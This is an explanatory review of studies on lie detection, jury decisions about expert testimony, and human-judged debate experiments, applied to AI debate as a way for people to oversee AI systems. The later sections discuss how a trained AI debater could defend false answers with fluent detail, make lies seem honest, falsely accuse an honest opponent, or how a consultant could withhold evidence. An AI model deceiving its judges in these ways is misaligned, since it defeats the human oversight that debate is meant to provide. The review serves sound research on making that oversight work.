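The cues may be even weaker than the modest correlations in the table suggest. Much of the evidence comes from DePaulo and colleagues (2003), who reviewed 158 possible cues and concluded that "the looks and sounds of deceit are faint". Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, describe a later analysis by Luke (2019), who found signs that researchers had failed to report some negative results. Luke's simulations don't show that every cue is useless, but they do show that small studies and selective publication could have produced the existing literature even if that were true.

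### Whether some people are better at it

In a second meta-analysis, Bond and DePaulo (2008) found that listeners barely differ in how accurately they detect lies, so developers are unlikely to find a few exceptional people to recruit as judges. Speakers differ more, and some seem honest or dishonest whether or not they are telling the truth.

A high score on one short test is weak evidence of skill at detecting lies. Suppose 41 equally able listeners each have a 54% chance of classifying any statement correctly. On a test of 16 statements, the top scorer will usually get at least 12 right, or 75%, by luck alone. Anyone using such a test to select skilled listeners would need to test the high scorers again on new statements.

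Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In 20 comparisons using the same statements, Bond and DePaulo found no reliable difference between ordinary people and professionals such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors. Aamodt and Custer (2006) found much the same in their meta-analysis, with professionals averaging about 55.5% accuracy and other people about 54%.

The lies in these experiments are often trivial, but accuracy seems to be low for serious lies too. Brennen and Magnussen cite studies of videotaped police interviews with suspects later confirmed guilty, in which accuracy was not much above chance. They report similar results for televised appeals by crime victims' relatives, some of whom turned out to have committed the crime themselves.

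Training people to detect lies improves their accuracy modestly. Hauch and colleagues (2016) combined 30 studies and found an average improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. On a test with 16 statements, where luck alone produces a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, this would be a gain of roughly four points. Training people to attend to what speakers say helped more than training them to read body language. Brennen and Magnussen describe a test of a commercial idea, training people to notice fleeting facial expressions. Participants scored below chance after this training.

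Other researchers have suggested that people detect lies unconsciously and would do better to trust their intuition. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*, argues that intuition's apparent advantage is largely an illusion. In two well-known experiments, indirect measures produced effects of 0.32 and 0.27, smaller than the usual 0.40 from asking people directly. They looked better only because the people asked directly in those experiments did unusually badly. Other researchers failed to reproduce a separate set of results supporting the idea.

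### The truth default and the share of lies

Levine explains truth bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people passively believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. The default makes communication and cooperation efficient, but leaves people open to occasional deception. People abandon it only if they deliberately consider whether the speaker might be lying.

Listeners are more passive in this theory than in Mercier and Sperber's account of epistemic vigilance, in which people continually screen what they hear. In both accounts, people can become suspicious when something seems wrong. The main difference is whether they are already checking for problems before that happens.

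The standard experiment can't show how trusting people are in daily life, because asking them whether a statement is a lie gives them a reason to be suspicious. Bond and DePaulo think people are probably more trusting outside the laboratory. They also suggest that listeners are reluctant to accuse someone of lying, and that speakers try to appear honest.

Another possibility is that truth bias is a sensible guess. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory that when a statement offers few clues, people rely on how common lying is in that situation. Most people tell the truth most of the time, so assuming honesty usually makes sense. In a setting where people expect lies, the same reasoning could produce a bias towards disbelief.

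Truth bias also makes accuracy depend on the share of lies. If p is the share of statements that are lies, and listeners keep the average rates from the meta-analysis, then:

accuracy = 0.47p + 0.61(1 − p)

The table applies this formula to three settings. It also shows how often a statement that listeners call a lie really is one, and how well someone would do by believing everything.

| Share of statements that are lies | Listeners' accuracy | "Lie" verdicts that are correct | Accuracy from believing everything |
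|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 12% | 90% |
| 50% | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 90% | 48% | 92% | 10% |

In the first setting, ten of 100 statements are lies. Listeners catch about five of them and wrongly reject about 35 of the 90 truths. Someone who believed every statement would be right much more often but would never catch a lie. In practice, listeners might become more suspicious if they knew that lies were common, which would change these rates.

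A debate judge can't believe both answers, but truth bias could affect how they treat individual statements. A debater defending the right answer may exaggerate, and one defending the wrong answer may say mostly true things. If Levine is right, a judge may accept a false supporting claim and not question it until the opponent objects.

### Checking instead of watching

Levine stresses that the 54% average applies to narrow conditions, in which listeners judge statements immediately, half of the statements are lies, and the speaker's behaviour is the only clue. He counts more than two dozen experiments since 2006 in which people did much better using other approaches, such as comparing a speaker's claims with evidence.

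People seem to discover lies this way outside the laboratory too. Junger and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues (2002) in which people reported how they had discovered a lie. The most common single source was information from a third party (32%), followed by physical evidence (18%). People detected only 15% of the lies at the time of telling and took more than a day to discover 60% of them. The study could not include undiscovered lies, but it suggests that people seldom catch liars by watching them.

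Relevant knowledge can also help people recognise deception before they fall for it. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 Dutch adults and asked 958 who had encountered a fraud but not fallen for it what had protected them. About 69% said they had recognised the fraud. People who relied on such knowledge were less likely to have become victims, while those who used other strategies, such as searching for information, were more likely. People probably search for information mainly when a fraud is convincing, so searching may not have caused the harm.

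An interviewer who has evidence can withhold it at first to see whether a suspect contradicts it. Suppose a camera recorded Dan entering a shop shortly before a theft, and Dan doesn't know this. If the interviewer shows him the recording first, Dan can invent an innocent reason for his visit. If the interviewer first asks him where he was, a guilty Dan may deny having been near the shop, while an innocent Dan has less reason to hide it. The interviewer then compares his answer with the recording.

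Hartwig and colleagues (2006) trained police recruits to disclose evidence strategically. The trained recruits correctly classified about 85% of the mock suspects they interviewed, compared with 56% for untrained recruits. Training worked because it led liars to contradict the evidence more often, which was a much better cue to deception than their manner.

Active questioning without such evidence seems less effective. In the "cognitive approach", interviewers make lying more mentally demanding, ask questions the speaker did not expect, and encourage the speaker to say more. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis that estimated the approach's accuracy at 60%, or 55% after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. A judge who asks debaters clever questions may therefore gain little unless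 the answers can be checked.

### Relying on detail alone

Verschuere and colleagues tested a simpler way to improve accuracy. In nine studies, they told people to judge how detailed a statement was, or in some cases how easily someone could verify its details, and to ignore everything else.

The first three studies used written alibis from students. The honest students described what they had been doing on campus. The liars had just taken part in a staged exam theft but claimed to have been on campus for ordinary reasons. In the second and third studies, with 338 participants in total, people who judged honesty in their own way rated lies and truths almost the same, while those who judged how detailed the alibis were gave clearly higher scores to the truths.

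The researchers then averaged many people's ratings of each statement and used a cut-off from one study to classify statements in the other. Accuracy was 65% to 67% using ratings of detail and 69% to 70% using ratings of verifiability, compared with 50% to 52% using ratings of honesty. Because these figures are based on averaged ratings, they don't show how well a single judge would do.

The method also worked on German interview transcripts, and when participants knew it was meant to detect lies. In a small test with 44 live interviews, four interviewers rated detail from 0 to 10 and judged any statement that scored 6 or more to be true. They classified 79% of the statements correctly (91% of truths and 67% of lies). The choice of cue matters. In a separate experiment using videos, ratings of how much speakers averted their gaze barely distinguished liars from truth-tellers.

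The last two studies tested whether judging detail alone works better than judging it alongside three other cues, such as whether the speaker admits to forgetting something. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 participants. The "explicit rule" told people how to turn their rating of detail into a verdict:

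| | Original studies | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Detail alone, without an explicit rule | 58.9% | 62.4% |
| Several cues, compared with the group above | 54.3% | 64.2% |
| Detail alone, with an explicit rule | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| Several cues, compared with the group above | 59.1% | 64.2% |

The replication compared two groups that judged by detail alone with the same group that used several cues. The detail-only group given the explicit rule did better than the several-cue group, although its advantage was less than half as large as in the original study. The detail-only group without the rule did slightly worse than the several-cue group. Zickfeld and Elbæk's results therefore support the claim that guidance can raise accuracy above the usual 54%, but give much weaker support to the idea that people should ignore every cue except detail.

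Verschuere and colleagues note that their speakers lied because the experimenters told them to, and that the statements were about recent personal experiences. An honest person can easily remember details of such experiences, while a liar has to make them up. The researchers also warn that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible.

### How far this applies to AI debaters

AI debaters may not show even the faint signs of lying that people do. A person who lies about their afternoon has to invent events, keep the story consistent and perhaps control their nerves. An AI system can produce a long, specific and fluent account of something that never happened. It can also defend a false answer because it is mistaken rather than lying, and a judge looking for signs of dishonesty would then find none.

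Bond and DePaulo found that planned lies were slightly harder to detect than unplanned ones, and a trained debater would in effect have rehearsed many times. But listeners who had previously seen or heard a speaker scored 55.9%, compared with 52.3% for those who had not. A judge who sees many debates by the same system might learn its habits, if someone tells the judge which of its earlier answers were false.

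Training an AI debater to win when it defends false answers could remove any habit that a judge learned to recognise, and could also make judges do worse than chance. Levine says he has designed experiments that reliably produce accuracy below 50%. An experimenter can get this result by showing listeners only liars who seem honest and truth-tellers who seem dishonest, so that the listeners' usual impressions mislead them. Training the debater would similarly favour whatever makes false answers seem honest.

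This is a particular problem for a rule based on detail. On a scientific question, the true answer may be no more detailed than the false one, and a language model can easily add convincing detail. In Weisberg's study, irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more appealing to participants. A judge who relied on the amount of detail could give a dishonest debater an easy way to win.

The results on checking evidence are more encouraging for debate, because the opponent knows the material and has a reason to expose contradictions. But the opponent is also trying to win, unlike many of the third parties who reveal lies in ordinary life. A dishonest debater can falsely accuse an honest one of contradicting the evidence, and a judge who can't check the accusation still has to decide which debater to believe.

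Strategic disclosure may also be much less effective in debates. It worked in the police experiment because the suspects didn't know what evidence the interviewer had. When both debaters have read the same document, the dishonest one knows which passages the opponent could quote and can prepare a story that fits them. Debate organisers could restore some of the surprise by making debaters answer specific questions before they see each other's replies, or by giving them different evidence.

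A judge who can't rely on surprise can still ask for a quotation to check, as in Irving and Askell's trials, but has to understand what the quotation shows.

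## Studies of jurors and expert witnesses

The trial is probably the oldest institution in which lay people decide between opposing advocates. Lawyers present rival cases to jurors who have no stake in the outcome and usually know little about the subject. When a case depends on science, each side may call its own expert, and the jurors must choose between two people who know far more than they do. The judge of an AI debate is in much the same position.

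Courts give jurors some help that a debate judge may not get. Under the rules of evidence, a trial judge can exclude unreliable testimony. Witnesses who knowingly lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, so an expert who wants to mislead has good reason to exaggerate or leave things out instead of inventing them. Jurors in a criminal trial who can't decide also have a default that a debate judge lacks, because they must acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

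The biggest difficulty for researchers is that they seldom know the correct verdict in a real trial. Some have compared juries' verdicts with those of the judges who heard the same evidence. Others have staged mock trials, in which they can decide how good the evidence is.

### Agreement between juries and trial judges

In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked 555 trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal cases that went before juries in the 1950s. Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the comparison with 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Phoenix area, the Bronx and Washington, DC. When they counted hung juries as half acquittals and half convictions, as Kalven and Zeisel had, they got nearly the same results:

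| | 1950s | 2000–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Only the trial judge would convict | 19% | 19% |
| Only the jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

Trial judges and juries agreed in 78% of the earlier cases and 75% of the later ones. When they disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. Kalven and Zeisel thought these disagreements happened mainly in close cases, where the evidence could support either verdict. On their view, close evidence "liberates" jurors to act on values that the law leaves out (Farrell and Givelber, 2010, *Liberation Reconsidered*).

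Eisenberg and colleagues asked the trial judges to rate the evidence against each defendant from 1 to 7. Agreement was lowest in the middle of the scale:

| Trial judge's rating of the evidence | Cases | Agreement | Only the trial judge would convict | Only the jury convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (1–2) | 26 | 81% | 0 cases | 5 cases |
| Medium (3–5) | 149 | 70% | 35 cases | 10 cases |
| Strong (6–7) | 113 | 86% | 15 cases | 1 case |

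Juries seem to respond to evidence much as trial judges do, but to require more of it before they convict. When trial judges rated the evidence at 4, they would have convicted about 65% of defendants, while juries convicted about half. At 5, the figures were over 90% for trial judges and nearly 80% for juries. In signal detection terms, juries and judges seem to differ more in response bias than in discrimination.

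Jurors also rated the evidence, but only after the trial, so they may have adjusted their ratings to fit their verdicts. They had convicted in 95 of the 97 cases where they rated the evidence as strong.

People's stated standards of proof can also be misleading. Eisenberg and colleagues cite a survey in which trial judges put "beyond reasonable doubt" at a probability of 89% and the lower standard for civil cases at 61%. Jurors put them at 79% and 77%. If jurors and judges applied the standards they stated, jurors would convict more readily than trial judges, but in real cases they convict less readily.

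If jurors struggle to follow the evidence, they should disagree with trial judges more often in complicated cases, but Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign of this. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* reports that in Kalven and Zeisel's earlier study of personal-injury cases, trial judges and juries agreed on the verdict 79% of the time, and the rate was the same for easy and difficult cases. These results are reassuring only if trial judges understand complicated evidence themselves.

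### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two people who agree may both be wrong. In *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (2006), the statistician Bruce Spencer worked out what researchers can infer about accuracy from agreement rates when nobody knows the correct verdicts.

Suppose a trial judge and a jury each have a probability p of reaching the correct verdict, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

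agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Excluding hung juries, Spencer put agreement between judge and jury at 77% in the newer cases. If p is the accuracy of each, a p of 0.87 fits this figure, because both would be right about 76% of the time and both wrong just under 2% of the time. A p of 0.13 fits equally well, because a judge and jury who were both usually wrong would agree just as often. Spencer took the higher value, which implies that at least one jury verdict in eight was wrong. The same method gives an accuracy of 89% for the 1950s cases.

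These estimates are probably too high, because trial judges and juries hear the same witnesses and can make the same mistakes. If a confident but mistaken eyewitness convinces both, their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Spencer showed that such shared errors inflate the estimates if judges are on average at least as accurate as juries.

Much of the 77% agreement would also be expected by chance. Trial judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time even if their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.47 for the 1950s cases and 0.38 for the newer ones.

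Under stronger assumptions, Spencer estimated that juries in the newer cases convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. About 10% of convictions would then be wrong, with a standard error of three percentage points. The four courts were not a representative sample, so these figures don't describe American juries in general.

The same reasoning applies to using agreement among debate judges as a sign that debates work. If one well-made but misleading argument persuades five judges, they will all agree on the wrong answer.

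### Whether jurors notice a flawed study

Researchers have more control in mock trials. They can write two versions of an expert's testimony, one describing a sound study and the other a flawed one, and see whether people notice the difference.

Much of this research followed the US Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), which made trial judges responsible for checking that scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The court expected judges' instructions, cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect jurors from any bad science that got through. The psychologist Margaret Kovera, who has spent much of her career testing these assumptions, reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

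In one of these experiments, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2008), in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias*, gave 248 people eligible for jury service a summary of a trial about sexual harassment at work. An expert described a study of whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women. Each participant read one of four versions:

- **Sound:** Some men saw sexualised advertisements and others saw ordinary ones. A woman who did not know which advertisements each man had seen then interviewed him.
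- **No control group:** All the men saw sexualised advertisements, so there was nothing to compare their behaviour with.
- **Confound:** One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed the rest. Any difference between the groups could have been due to the interviewer.
- **Experimenter bias:** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected the results.

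Participants rated the study and the expert more highly when the study was sound than when it had no control group. They didn't rate the sound version reliably higher than the other two flawed versions, and none of the flaws affected their verdicts.

*I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports a similar experiment with 223 people in California, using a different kind of case. A man was on trial for sexually abusing his stepdaughter, and a defence expert described a study of how suggestive questions affect children's memories. Again, participants rated the study lower only when it had no control group, and its quality did not affect their verdicts.

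The experiment also tested whether participants remembered the relevant facts. Of those who read the version with experimenter bias, 90% correctly recalled that the interviewer knew the study's purpose and expected results. Of those who read the version with a confound, 86% correctly recalled that only the children asked suggestive questions were also asked about minor details. Most participants knew the facts that made the study unreliable but did not see why they mattered. An honest debater who quotes the damaging sentence from an opponent's source may therefore achieve little without explaining the flaw it reveals.

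Legal training doesn't seem to help people spot flawed studies. *I Spy with My Little Eye* describes an experiment in which trial judges said whether they would admit testimony based on the advertisement study. They would have admitted the sound version 17% of the time, the version with no control group 11%, the version with a confound 17% and the version with experimenter bias 24%. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. According to the Association for Psychological Science article, 95% of lawyers said they would try to exclude the testimony, whether or not the study was sound, and they criticised the methods of the sound study as often as those of the flawed ones.

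### Credentials and complicated testimony

When people can't evaluate a study, they may judge the person describing it instead. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) tested this with testimony about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had made a worker ill. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) summarises this line of research, reporting that when experts used complicated language, mock jurors were less likely to recognise flaws in the evidence and more likely to rely on the experts' credentials, their pay and how often they testified. An expert with good credentials and weak evidence therefore has a reason to use complicated language.

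Jurors don't always respond to such cues in the expected way. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, participants did not generally rate the expert's study more highly when a scientific journal had published it. In a mock trial described in *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), varying how much an expert knew had statistically detectable effects on jurors, but these were too small to help much in predicting their decisions. Knowing more than the opponent may therefore not be enough for an honest debater to win.

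### Cross-examination

Cross-examination is the courtroom's closest equivalent to a debater's rebuttal. A lawyer questions the other side's expert in front of the jury and tries to expose weaknesses.

Cross-examination helps jurors notice some flaws in expert evidence. Kovera reports that a scientifically informed cross-examination made mock jurors more aware that a study had no control group (Austin and Kovera, 2015). In other experiments, it didn't help jurors recognise a study that failed to measure what it claimed to measure, or a psychological test that gave inconsistent results. A missing control group may be easier to explain in a few questions because it is obvious that a comparison needs something to compare with.

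Cross-examination may also be less effective when jurors distrust a whole kind of evidence. Suppose they have to sentence a murderer, and two psychologists disagree about whether he will be dangerous in the future. One relies on her impression from an interview, and the other on a statistical method that has made more accurate predictions. The jurors might give more weight to the interview, even after a lawyer has cross-examined the psychologist who conducted it.

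Jurors may find a personal assessment of one man more relevant than a statistic about people like him. To correct this, a lawyer would have to persuade them that their idea of good evidence is mistaken, which is probably harder than pointing out a gap in one study. An honest debater would face the same task whenever the best evidence is a kind the judge instinctively distrusts.

### What an opposing expert adds

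An opposing expert is more like a second debater than a cross-examining lawyer is, because the expert knows the subject and can explain at length what is wrong with the other side's evidence. The Supreme Court assumed that opposing experts would help jurors recognise bad science.

Psychologists distinguish two effects that an opposing expert might have. With sensitisation, jurors get better at separating good science from bad. With scepticism, they trust all the experts less, whatever the quality of the evidence. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to vary both the quality of the first expert's study and whether an opposing expert testifies. Here are some invented results, showing the percentage of jurors who accept the first expert's conclusion:

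| | Sound study | Flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60% | 60% |
| Opposing expert, if jurors become sensitised | 60% | 30% |
| Opposing expert, if jurors become sceptical | 40% | 40% |

An opposing expert can make jurors better at distinguishing sound studies from flawed ones (sensitisation) or simply less willing to accept either (scepticism, a change in response bias). Both effects reduce the number of jurors who accept a flawed study, so if the experimenters had used only the flawed study, they might have concluded that the expert had educated the jurors in both cases. Including a sound study showed that the sceptical jurors had not become better at judging quality, because they were less likely to accept that study too.

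In an experiment by Levett and Kovera (2008), participants read about a child-abuse trial in which a defence expert described either a sound study or one without a control group. Some participants read no opposing testimony. Others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who discussed the study's methods in one version but not in the other.

Opposing testimony seemed to make participants sceptical of the defence expert rather than more sensitive to the quality of the expert's study. Participants convicted more often when they had read opposing testimony, regardless of whether the defence expert's study was sound and whether the prosecution expert discussed its methods. The one hint of sensitisation was that participants rated the sound study above the flawed one only when the opposing expert had discussed the methods, and even then the difference was only marginally significant.

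*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) describes three further experiments, which used a sexual-harassment case, research on children's suggestibility and a murder trial. Conventional opposing experts again made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony. Levett also tried changes meant to reduce the influence of jurors' attitudes and the experts' credentials. She thought these changes might help but needed more testing.

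Jurors may be sceptical partly because they take disagreement between experts as a sign that the science is unsettled. Kovera reports that opposing testimony made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the first expert's research, and that they then doubted both experts. This is sensible for someone who can't evaluate the research, since experts probably disagree more often about doubtful claims than about well-established ones. But in court, a lawyer can hire someone to dispute almost anything, and the rules of a debate may guarantee a dispute. A judge can't learn which side is right from a disagreement that would have occurred either way.

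Participants in Levett and Kovera's experiment could disregard both experts and still consider the other evidence, including the child's testimony, but a debate judge who disregards both debaters has only their own prior belief. Equal distrust of both sides would therefore make the debate useless, though it would not push the judge towards the wrong answer.

An opposing expert can help jurors more with the right presentation. Jones and Kovera (2015) had the expert use a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in the other expert's study and how those flaws undermined its conclusions. According to Kovera, this helped jurors distinguish good evidence from bad. The demonstration also explained why the flaws mattered. Participants in the earlier experiments had noticed the relevant facts but seemed to lack such an explanation.

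### Two experts and a jury

Salerno and colleagues came closer to a debate by having two experts defend opposite conclusions. They adapted the PCB trial and played recordings of it to 192 students, divided into 32 juries of six. One expert described a study that linked PCBs to cancer in rats, and the other described one that found no link. One study was much better than the other because it had a control group, gave the rats PCBs in a more realistic way and had passed peer review.

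The researchers gave the experts similar credentials and pay, and varied which side had the better study, so they could treat the verdict that matched the better study as correct.

Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about matters such as their qualifications and fees. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated the experts' credibility from 1 to 6 before and after discussing the case. These were the averages:

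| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawyer pointed out the flaws** | | |
| Expert with the better study | 4.52 | 5.07 |
| Expert with the weaker study | 4.45 | 3.52 |
| **Lawyer did not point out the flaws** | | |
| Expert with the better study | 4.64 | 4.76 |
| Expert with the weaker study | 4.88 | 4.36 |

When the lawyer had pointed out the flaws, jurors rated the two experts only 0.07 points apart before discussion and 1.55 points apart afterwards. Discussion made them think better of the stronger expert and worse of the weaker one, which is sensitisation rather than general scepticism. Even before discussion, they rated the weaker expert lower than did jurors who had not heard about the flaws (4.45 against 4.88). A debate judge working alone could not discuss the flaws with anyone.

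The juries had to choose between a good study and an obviously worse one, but only 13 of the 32 agreed on the correct verdict. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly as many must have agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one.

The jurors' individual verdicts are hard to reconcile with only 13 of the 32 juries being successful. On a scale from 1 (completely sure of the wrong verdict) to 22 (completely sure of the right one), jurors averaged about 17 after discussion. Even if every member of the 13 successful juries had scored 22, the other 19 juries would have needed an average of more than 13, still on the correct side of the scale. Either many jurors privately disagreed with their jury's verdict or some of the figures are wrong.

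In the transcripts, about 80% of the comments about the experts concerned the content of their testimony. Surprisingly, juries that spent a larger share of their comments on matters such as credentials were more likely to reach the correct verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who already favoured the better study used these points to win over fellow jurors who weren't following the science. With only 32 juries, the result barely reached statistical significance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

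### Other remedies

Courts can also use instructions to help jurors with expert evidence. The *Daubert* decision mentioned instructions on the burden of proof, which explain how sure jurors should be but not how to recognise a bad study. These instructions might therefore change how readily jurors convict without making them better at telling good evidence from bad. Instructions that explained control groups or confounds would be closer to the reasoning training that psychologists have tested on students, but that training works best with practice and feedback, and jurors get little of either during a trial.

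A court can also appoint its own expert, who works for neither side. This removes one reason for scepticism, but jurors might defer to the appointed expert even when that expert is wrong. The remedy is hard to transfer to AI debate, because organisers who had a neutral expert they could trust could ask that expert for the answer instead of holding a debate.

Another option is to question both experts together, so that they answer the same questions and respond to each other directly, somewhat as debaters do. Jurors would then hear a claim and the objection to it within minutes instead of on different days. In *Expert Evidence*, Kovera describes research on whether this practice improves jurors' decisions, but lists the analysis as ongoing.

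### How far mock trials can be trusted

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison because of their verdict, and many are students who read a short summary by themselves. Any of these differences from real trials could affect the results.

Using students as mock jurors may be less of a problem than it seems. *The Impact of Prior Trial Experience on Mock Jurors' Note Taking* cites earlier research that found no difference between the verdicts of students and other people. But students may still respond differently to evidence. Levett and Kovera's attempt to vary how credible an expert seemed worked in a pilot with students but not with members of the public. The experiments on missing control groups and confounds used people eligible for jury service, so their results don't depend on students.

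Using written summaries also seems to make little difference. *I Spy with My Little Eye* cites an experiment by Pezdek and colleagues (2009) in which expert testimony about eyewitnesses affected people in much the same way whether they read the trial or watched it on video. If anything, reading should make flaws easier to spot, because people can reread difficult passages. Debate judges also read, so written summaries suit the study of AI debate better than the study of real trials.

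The absence of discussion makes it harder to predict what juries will do, as the change in Salerno's credibility ratings shows. This limitation matters less for a debate with a single judge.

Some experiments also leave out the opposing side. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* describes a study in which the quality of research evidence did not affect people's judgments of guilt. The researchers warn against concluding that quality doesn't matter in court. Their participants read short case summaries without adversarial argument, discussion or competing evidence, and all the research pointed towards innocence.

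Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, points out that researchers can almost never observe real criminal juries deliberating, and that some of the best-known recent research programmes have reached opposing conclusions about how well juries perform.

In the experiments on scientific evidence, the researchers had the advantage of knowing where the flaws were, because they had planted them. The flaws were also standard ones that any course in research methods covers. An AI debater might defend a false answer with a mistake that no textbook describes, and its opponent would have to find the mistake before explaining it to the judge.

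## Experiments with human judges of debates

Mock trials resemble AI debates, but since 2022 researchers have also asked people to judge actual debates about questions with known answers. Judges did little better than chance in some experiments and picked the right answer almost nine times out of ten in others.

### Short debates about long passages

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues ran two of the earliest experiments, using QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people who knew a passage wrote convincing arguments for the correct answer and for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole passage then saw both arguments. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate.

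In *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues added a round of counterarguments because debaters can't reply to each other in a single round. Judges still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

In the first experiment, judges did improve when they received short extracts selected from the passage, so they could evidently use the right text when they had it. Arguments about the text may have helped less because one of the two writers was trying to mislead the judges.

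### Hidden passages and verified quotations

Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but hid the entire passage from the judge. Two human debaters could read all of it. They argued over several rounds and could reveal short quotations that the software checked against the passage. In the consultancies, a human adviser argued for the correct answer half the time.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Michael and colleagues traced 46% of the judges' errors in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, and 52% of their errors in consultancies to consultants who kept the relevant evidence from them. More skilled debaters should make fewer mistakes, whereas more skilled consultants should hide evidence better. A comparison with AI debaters, who were less skilled than the humans, fitted this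 expectation, since greater skill went with higher judge accuracy in debates and lower judge accuracy in consultancies.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions of the same kind, again with a hidden passage and verified quotations. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who answered without a debate. Choosing more persuasive arguments for both debaters made judges more accurate, as expected if the truth is easier to argue for.

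Verified quotations may explain much of the improvement since the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. Suppose the question is why a ship's doctor in a story refuses to go ashore. One debater says that she fears infection, and the other says that she is hiding a crime. If the judge has only their word for it, he has little basis for choosing between them. But if the honest debater quotes a sentence in which the doctor burns a letter from the port's police, the dishonest debater can't deny that the sentence exists and has to explain it away. Either debater can still quote selectively, but the opponent has the same passage and can quote what was left out.

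How much a judge can gain from a debate also depends on how much of the passage they already know. A judge who has seen none of it starts not far above chance and has a lot to learn from the debaters, while one who knows part of it has less to gain and may have already formed an opinion that the debate has to change.

Other changes could also have contributed, such as longer exchanges and more practised debaters. The experiments also used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with having no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy. Consultancy can leave judges worse off than hearing nobody, so debate can beat it without helping the judge. Khan's experiment gives better evidence that debate itself helped, because people scored higher with a debate than the 60% they scored without one.

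### Contested claims about COVID-19

People seldom have opinions about a story they haven't read, so these experiments could not show what happens when a judge already believes the wrong answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

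From 650 candidates, the researchers recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Each judge rated a claim true or false, took part in a debate or a consultancy, and then rated the claim again. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It had reference sources that the judges could not see. Judges could ask questions during the three rounds. These are the percentages of correct ratings over 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

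| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptical ones (4.7 points). But debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its advantage differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

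This may be because the consultant misled sceptical judges less often. When it argued for the wrong answer, sceptical judges ended up agreeing with it 53% of the time and mainstream judges 71% of the time. When it argued for the right answer, the two groups agreed with it about equally often (82% for sceptical judges and 86% for mainstream judges). People who doubt official accounts of the pandemic may also be slower to trust a confident adviser.

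However, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13 in a statistical model that accounted for the same people judging many claims). Rahman and colleagues also report conflicting p-values for whether debate beat consultancy among sceptical judges, with 0.2 in the text and below 0.01 in a figure caption.

Consultancy judges may have scored lower only because they tended to believe the one speaker they heard. Signal detection theory allows a rough check. Judges sided with the consultant in 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.67. If they had discriminated equally well but not leaned towards the consultant, they would have scored about 63%, still well below the 70% that judges reached after debates. This tendency therefore seems to account for only about three of the ten percentage points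 between the two procedures.

Debate also made judges' confidence more informative than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which treats confidence as a probability and averages the squared gap between that probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and somebody who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

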